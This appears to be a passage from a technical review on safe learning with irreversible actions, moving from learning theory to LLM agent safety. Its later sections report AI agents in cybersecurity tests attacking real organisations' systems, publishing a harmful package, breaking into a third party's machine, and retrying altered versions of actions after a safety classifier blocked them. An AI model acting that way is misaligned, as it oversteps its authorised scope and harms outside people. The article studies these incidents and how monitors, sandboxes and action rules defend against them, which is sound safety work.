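An agent may also have a safe way to decline a task. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent sees a new input each round and either abstains, which earns 0, or acts on an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them. Suppose L is 1 and every input lies 1,000 units away. Acting might earn 1 point every time or lose 999 every time. If it earns 1, an agent that never acts gives up 1,000 points over 1,000 rounds. If it loses 999, an agent that acts even once loses at least 999 points. When both cases are equally likely, no strategy can bring the expected regret much below 500.

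Liaw and Plaut show that cautious learning works when inputs come from a fixed distribution. Their agent acts only within a certain distance of familiar inputs, and that distance is larger for longer runs. The agent also stops acting wherever its data show that acting is harmful.

### Evidence has to come before commitment

Most machines lie between these cases. They can learn something safely, but perhaps not enough. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, works out how much reward they lose as a result.

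The central concept is commitment, the first action that leaves no safe continuation under some model still thought possible. Suppose the earlier train is travelling at 20 m/s with 140 m left, and its brakes may deliver either 2 or 1.5 m/s². Accelerating would be a commitment, because the weaker brakes could then no longer stop the train in time. Braking would not, because even the weaker brakes would stop it in 133.3 m. Any evidence that justifies accelerating must arrive before the train accelerates, because the next speed reading would come too late to reverse the commitment.

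Precommitment information is the most evidence that any safe policy can collect before it commits. Saligrama measures it in nats, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average natural logarithm of how many times likelier the observations are under the true model than under the alternative. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, and 2 nats to a factor of about 7.4.

The learner must keep its probability of a safety violation below a limit η under every model it started with. It may therefore commit when the dangerous model is true only very rarely. But if its observations are nearly the same under both models, its behaviour must be nearly the same too. A learner that almost never commits on a dangerous machine then can't commit very often on a harmless one, where committing would pay. In its simplest form, the theorem states that on the harmless machine

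loss ≥ G (½e⁻ᴵ − α) − ζ

Here G is the reward the learner can get only by committing, and I is the precommitment information. α is the highest probability of commitment that the safety rule allows on the dangerous machine, and ζ is a small correction for runs that violate the rule. The loss is relative to a controller that knows from the start which machine it has.

The loss is large when committing is worth a lot and I is small. If I stays below a fixed limit however long the machine runs, the learner loses a fixed fraction of G.

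### A device that can overheat

Saligrama's main example is a device with limited thermal headroom. In each of T rounds, the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns u points. The command uses θu² of the headroom, where θ measures wear, and the headroom must never fall below zero. The controller then reads θu plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the device starts with 4 units of headroom and runs for 1,000 rounds. It is either healthy (θ = 0) or worn (θ = 1). A healthy device can run at full power throughout and earn 1,000 points. A worn one would use up its headroom after four rounds at full power. It earns much more, 63.2 points in total, with a command of about 0.063 in every round.

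A controller that doesn't know which device it has must at first stay within the worn device's limits. Each command u provides u²/2 nats of evidence and, on a worn device, uses u² of headroom. The 4 units of headroom therefore provide at most 2 nats, however the controller divides them among commands. Waiting provides no evidence, because a command of zero produces only noise.

Saligrama sets the permitted risk at 1/T², which is one in a million here. The controller needs observations about a million times more likely on a healthy device than on a worn one if it is to go to full power nearly always on the healthy device but only once in a million times on the worn one. That takes 2 ln T, or 13.8 nats, of evidence, about seven times as much as the controller can safely collect.

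Committing is worth 1,000 − 63.2 = 936.8 points on a healthy device. With I = 2, the simple formula gives a loss of at least

936.8 × (0.0677 − 0.000001) − 0.001 ≈ 63.4

Any learner that satisfies the safety rule therefore falls at least 63 points short of the healthy device's 1,000. (The resemblance to the worn device's total of 63.2 is a coincidence.)

This figure greatly understates the problem because the simple formula is a loose version of Saligrama's theorem. Solving the exact version numerically for this device shows that, on a healthy device, the learner can commit in at most about 18% of runs, so it loses at least 769 points on average. The limit is lower for longer runs. Over a million rounds, the learner needs 27.6 nats but can still collect only 2, so it can commit in at most about 8% of runs.

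The loss is this large because the healthy device does not wear at all. If its θ were 0.25 instead of 0, even a controller given this value could earn only 126.5 points in 1,000 rounds. Committing would then be worth 63.2 points instead of 936.8. The learner would still lose much of that, but both the gain from committing and the loss would grow only with the square root of T.

The same obstacle arises in problems other than overheating. Saligrama also studies a controller that must keep a quantity steady using two input channels, without knowing which one uses up a hidden safety margin. The loss again grows in proportion to time. In one version, the controller can push in either direction, but reversing a push uses up more of the margin instead of restoring it.

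### Safe tests that can be repeated

Brakes are different because they can be tested without using anything up. In Saligrama's positive example, a vehicle repeatedly starts at distance D from a wall, chooses its initial speed and then brakes as hard as it can. Its reward is the initial speed. The braking strength θ is fixed but unknown, and the vehicle gets a noisy measurement of it each time. If θ were known, the best speed would be √(2Dθ), which stops the vehicle exactly at the wall.

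The learner starts by assuming the lowest strength it considers possible. After each stop, it calculates a range of plausible values for θ and chooses its next speed as if the lowest were true. Hard braking is then both safe and informative. Saligrama proves that the total loss over T runs is at most a constant times √(T log T). If that constant is 1, the average loss per run is at most 0.083 after 1,000 runs and 0.011 after 100,000.

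In the simulation, D was 1, the true strength was 1 and the learner knew only that the strength lay between 0.5 and 1.5. A permanently cautious controller would start at a speed of 1 instead of the best speed, 1.41, and lose about 2,070 points over 5,000 runs. The learner gradually approached the best speed. It never hit the wall in 20,000 simulated sequences, and the proof limits the risk to one in 25 million per sequence.

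Choosing cautiously within the range matters even with a lot of data. A vehicle that uses its best estimate of θ overshoots whenever the estimate is too high, which happens half the time. More measurements make the overshoot shorter but no less likely. By the tenth run, the vehicle has an 81% chance of having hit the wall at least once.

The theorem requires every test to be safe under all values of θ that are still possible, and to leave the vehicle able to run the next test. It also assumes that testing doesn't change θ. Brakes that lose strength with every hard stop would violate this assumption and be more like the device with limited headroom. More generally, an agent that can safely gather plenty of information may still have no safe way to reach the behaviour it learns is best.

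### Changing the experiment

An engineer may be able to change the device so that safe evidence keeps accumulating. If it recovers 0.05 units of headroom per round, it can safely use 54 units over 1,000 rounds and collect 27 nats of evidence. It passes the required 13.8 nats after about 470 rounds, so it must operate at low power for nearly half the run.

A gauge that measures the remaining headroom can work much faster than the original sensor, because it keeps showing the effect of past commands. The original sensor responds only to the current command, so its evidence stops when the command stops. After the controller uses one unit, a worn device has 3 units left and a healthy one has 4. If the gauge has the same noise as the original sensor, each further reading provides half a nat of evidence, even with the power off, and about 28 readings are enough.

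Partial knowledge can also help. In another of Saligrama's simulations, a fault affects one of eight components, and the controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds before it must act. It then divides its protection and its output among the components it hasn't ruled out. On average, 3.6 components remained. This closed 27.6% of the gap in reward between a controller that protects all eight components and one that knows the fault's location. The controller never ruled out the faulty component in 100,000 trials.

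### Paying with violations or outside knowledge

The limit also disappears if the operator permits a budget of violations instead of requiring every run to be almost certainly safe. The controller could then run the device at full power for 28 rounds and collect 14 nats. A worn device has only 4 units of headroom, and this would use 28. That may be acceptable if overheating slightly shortens the device's life, but not if it starts a fire. Saligrama notes that such budgets make near-optimal learning possible in linear bandits, a simpler class of problems in which actions don't change the state.

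Raising the permitted risk has a similar effect. With a limit of 10% instead of one in a million, the controller needs only about 2.3 nats, slightly more than the device provides. But up to one worn device in ten may then fail.

Outside knowledge avoids this risk if it is correct. For example, a workshop inspection that mistook a worn device for a healthy one only once in a million times could supply all the evidence at once. Most methods in earlier sections rely on such knowledge, such as the list of models in µ-learning or the limit L in SafeOpt. Kosoy observes that people already have enough prior knowledge for any task a person can do, but that it is often partly intuitive and hard to write down. An agent can get some of this knowledge by asking people.

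### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. The agent's chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe is the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes. The goal is for this chance to be nearly as high as the mentor's, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero.

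Their first theorem shows that, without further assumptions about the mentor's policy, any agent whose rate of asking the mentor questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others.

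Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and will be wrong in about half. If the risk can change by at most L = 1 per unit of distance between situations, a wrong action causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times. The agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

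The positive theorem needs two assumptions. The first, local generalisation, is that advice given in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with an extra risk of at most L times the distance between them. The agent must be able to measure that distance but doesn't need to know L. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. For example, the mentor might always brake below some fixed distance. The agent can learn this threshold if the distances it encounters vary enough.

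The agent learns to predict the mentor's answers, partly by asking at random times. It also asks whenever its proposed action is based on a situation too far from the current one. Good prediction limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the planned run gets longer, because the agent is more cautious on longer runs and asks more questions in total, although they make up a smaller share of the steps.

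An agent could avoid catastrophe without earning a good reward, simply by doing nothing useful. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could do both in an environment with traps and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under similar assumptions. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows a separate path. Entering a trap that the mentor avoids therefore counts as a failure, which it doesn't under asymptotic optimality.

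The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. It grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) for the 2024 algorithm and as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for the 2025 one. The table shows the share of steps on which the learner would ask a question in a run of a million steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
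| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten dimensions, a run would have to be about four million times as long to halve the later algorithm's share of questions. The agent becomes self-sufficient in theory, but a practical system would need a compact description of its situation or stronger assumptions.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, where each hypothesis describes both the environment and how an advisor behaves in it. It also assumes that the advisor always avoids traps and takes the best action with at least some small probability ε. The advisor's other actions may be poor, as long as they are safe.

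Kosoy's agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. It discards hypotheses that become very improbable. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, so the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and learns from what happens. µ-learning applies a similar test, but Kosoy's agent can delegate when no action passes.

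With a discount factor γ close to 1, the regret is of order (1 − γ)^¼ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of delegated steps is of order (1 − γ)^(−¼). For γ = 0.9999, which means planning about 10,000 steps ahead, these terms are 0.1 and 10. However, the regret bound is also multiplied by the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. For ten hypotheses this factor is about 32, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing unless the theorem's unspecified constant is small or the planning horizon is much longer.

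Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, can also learn to outperform its mentor. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over falls to zero, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid with hidden traps and a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 6.7% of its steps and got more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it doesn't check whether its own actions are safe, so it may still enter a trap while pursuing reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim only that its exploration is safe.

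They also give a reason to let a mentor demonstrate actions instead of only vetoing the agent's. A mentor may never carry out a long and dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but may still fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

All of these agents depend on what the mentor knows. A mentor who can't tell whether the device is worn would keep every command near 0.063 and earn 63.2 points. An agent that copied this perfectly would have no regret relative to the mentor, but on a healthy device it would be 936.8 points short. A train driver who hasn't heard that the brakes are worn is a more dangerous mentor, because if an agent asks for advice with 140 m left, the driver may tell it to accelerate.

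## How does the problem appear in AI agents that act through software?

An agent can also get wrong information from the people who set its task. In a series of cybersecurity tests, the testers told several AI agents that they had no internet access. The agents did have access, and they attacked the systems of real organisations as if these were part of the exercise.

These agents run on large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. The model picks an action, usually a command to run or a software tool to call, then reads the result and picks again. Nobody has equations of motion for this process, so the agent's safety model is a set of assumptions. The designer may assume that certain operations are harmless, that a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) is sealed, or that a rule checked before each call will stop anything dangerous.

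Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with separate rules for known-safe actions and speculation. The agent may read and search files freely because that changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the user's project because the user can review the changes with version control, which keeps earlier versions. A second language model, the classifier, must approve almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests. This design adds a check on any action its list of harmless operations doesn't cover, whereas JSC lifts its restrictions when its safety model fails.

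### Told that there was no internet

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated target and find hidden data. A configuration error had left a connection to the real internet open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July, and Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth. The four incidents involved seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

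In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a company's database. These actions would have been acceptable if everything the agent could reach had been simulated, but some of it was real.

The agent had plenty of evidence that the assumption was false. Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classed 79% of them as coming from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed whether the rest were real.

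Here, the program trying to complete the task also judged whether its own assumptions still held, whereas the train's learner has no influence on what its model monitor reports. The effect was much like a model monitor failing to fire when the readings contradict the model.

Better detection alone would not have been enough to stop the agent. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the target was real. The added signs raised the share of replays in which the agent wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as without them. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet prevented this in every replay, and in 22% of those replays the agent then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

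In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the agents kept describing their surroundings as simulated. It now considers that conclusion too strong and describes the agents' reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. The replays support this revision, but they may make the agents look more persistent than they are, because each replay resumes a transcript that already contains many of the agent's own questionable actions.

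Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. In replays, it continued to engage the company's system 69% of the time. Evidence that the business was real barely changed this rate (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator to zero. A model monitor would not have caught this mistake, because a system can respond exactly as predicted whether or not the agent has permission to use it. A software agent's safety model also has to include who owns each system and what the owner has agreed to.

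Correcting the false statement about internet access would not have solved the whole problem either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the agent went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Two of the agents also lacked a working fallback. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times after making its target unreachable, but the command to do so didn't work. It eventually broke into a third party's machine. An internal research model lost its target and searched for it on the real internet. When Anthropic replayed that incident with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the agent used it within four turns every time. This is good evidence that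 an agent should always have a permitted way to stop.

### Moving the monitor outside the agent

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that comes closer to a real model monitor. If an agent aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A software agent, unlike the train, can usually stop at once without causing an accident, so stopping is a good default.

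Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify the sandbox before each evaluation, check that the task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions. If the safety model fails because someone misconfigured the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. An agent may not keep following the instruction, however. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic added a reminder of the permitted scope as the last message before a harmful action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

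A monitor outside the agent can still repeat the agent's mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcript included the agent's written reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning.

The auto mode classifier doesn't receive the agent's reasoning. It also doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions, because web pages and files may contain hidden instructions meant to mislead it. This makes it a controller monitor. It can compare a proposed action with the assumed setting, but it has little chance of discovering that the setting is false. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

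Asking a human for approval is an unreliable safeguard, because people get used to approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline suggests that an agent should ask only about actions that matter.

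In an earlier test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate of misses could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

It is also hard to test how an agent behaves when its assumptions fail, because the agent may recognize the test as a simulation. In simulations based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In each of these runs, the agent had correctly described at least part of the setting as fake, so the figures don't show how often it would act this way against a system it considered real. Anthropic can't safely use real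 targets to find out.

### Rules and proofs for tool calls

Other researchers write the limits as rules that a program can check. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent proposes a money transfer and the recipient is not a family member, a rule can require the user's confirmation. The rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and took only milliseconds to check.

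However, a shield defines which actions are permitted, whereas each rule describes only what to stop, so a dangerous action goes ahead if nobody has written a rule for it. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write the rules for simulated household robots, about 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

Calls that are harmless individually can be dangerous in sequence. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can therefore require one call to come before another, such as a login before access to an account. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules about sequences on recorded runs. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), its general-purpose rules raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs, which is too many if each alarm stops the agent or interrupts a person.

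A verifier can check a whole plan by proof before the agent carries out any of it. In *Soteria* (2026), each tool has a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which the tool is supposed to make true. Suppose an airline's agent may cancel a ticket only within 24 hours of purchase. The verifier uses the postconditions of the tools that look up the booking and calculate its age to try to prove that no path through the plan reaches the cancellation too late. It also checks that the plan can't get stuck. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and Eckhoff, 2026) uses a similar check that returns a counterexample when a plan doesn't pass, so the agent can repair the plan before it has done anything that needs undoing.

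These methods are the closest equivalent to the train's verified controller, and the postconditions correspond to the braking strength B. If the booking tool returns an outdated purchase time, or the cancellation tool also cancels the return flight, the proof no longer applies. A model monitor for this agent would compare the result of each call with the tool's contract. It could detect the missing return flight only if the contract covered it and some tool reported it.

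Most runtime rules also lack an equivalent of the train's invariant, which guarantees that each permitted action leaves another safe one available. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors guarantee safety for only one or a few steps. Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent can complete its task safely, and the agent can find another unsafe route after a block. When Anthropic simulated auto mode's blocks for Mythos 5, the agent often tried a slightly different version of the same action.

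The range of possible actions causes more trouble than the missing equations. The train has only two actions, while a command line accepts any program. An agent allowed to run a general-purpose programming language can do almost anything, so auto mode suspends such permissions even if the user has granted them. Similar commands can also have very different effects. The command to delete a test database may differ by one word from the command to delete the database customers use, so SafeOpt's assumption that nearby choices are about equally safe can't be relied on here.

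Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes according to whether anyone can reverse their effects, and by default put unrecognised calls into the most restrictive class. They also show that a permission may need to depend on what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, their session guard requires approval before every call that could send data to an unapproved destination.

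They replayed recorded attacks, 29 of which they could link to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval of that action in all 29, while a rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But it flagged the 11 additional attacks only because it treated web browsing as a way to leak data, and the replays don't show whether a person would have refused the requests.

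### Trying actions in a copy

Unlike the train, software agents can try an uncertified action on a copy of their environment. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a system that creates separate branches of a file system. An agent can try a different solution in each branch, keep the one that works and discard the others. Creating a branch takes the same time however many files there are, because the system copies only what the agent changes. Speculation does no lasting damage as long as all its effects stay inside the branch. That requires a sealed sandbox, which the testers in the 2026 incidents wrongly assumed they had.

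Checkpoints carry over from robotics more directly. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and its environment to an earlier state, and keeps a memory of previous attempts so the agent can use what it learned. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always restore the context but can only partly restore the outside world. An agent that has paid an invoice may pay it again if the program restores only the context. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to limit what the agent may retry.

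Ideally, an agent has a recovery plan before it acts, like the earlier learner that could leave its certified region only with a stored plan for returning. *POLAR* (2026) criticises earlier agent systems because nobody can inspect their recovery path in advance. Its own system searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse a proposed action, and rejects the action if it isn't reversible enough.

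Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup can satisfy the first condition but not the third. For example, deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it.

In their registry of 536 tools, 203 do more than read, and 115 of these (57%) are in the most restrictive class. These are draft ratings, and the true share may be higher. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI assistant's help and rated 148 of them. He agreed with the draft on 75, rated 67 more restrictively and rated six less restrictively.

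Restoring even a perfect backup can do harm if other people share the system. In one experiment, someone else edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the agent's backup brought back the original text and erased the other person's work. A merging program could keep that work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but it couldn't resolve overlapping edits. A train doesn't have this problem, because returning to a safe speed doesn't erase anyone's work.

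Few agent systems can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and methods for reversing external effects such as payments were rarer still. *Parallax* (2026) saves the state before destructive actions but recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems, because a sent email or published message may be impossible to take back.

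This limit also applies to ordinary tasks. In one case from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would not withdraw the form. In the Mythos 5 incident, the repository removed the harmful package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.
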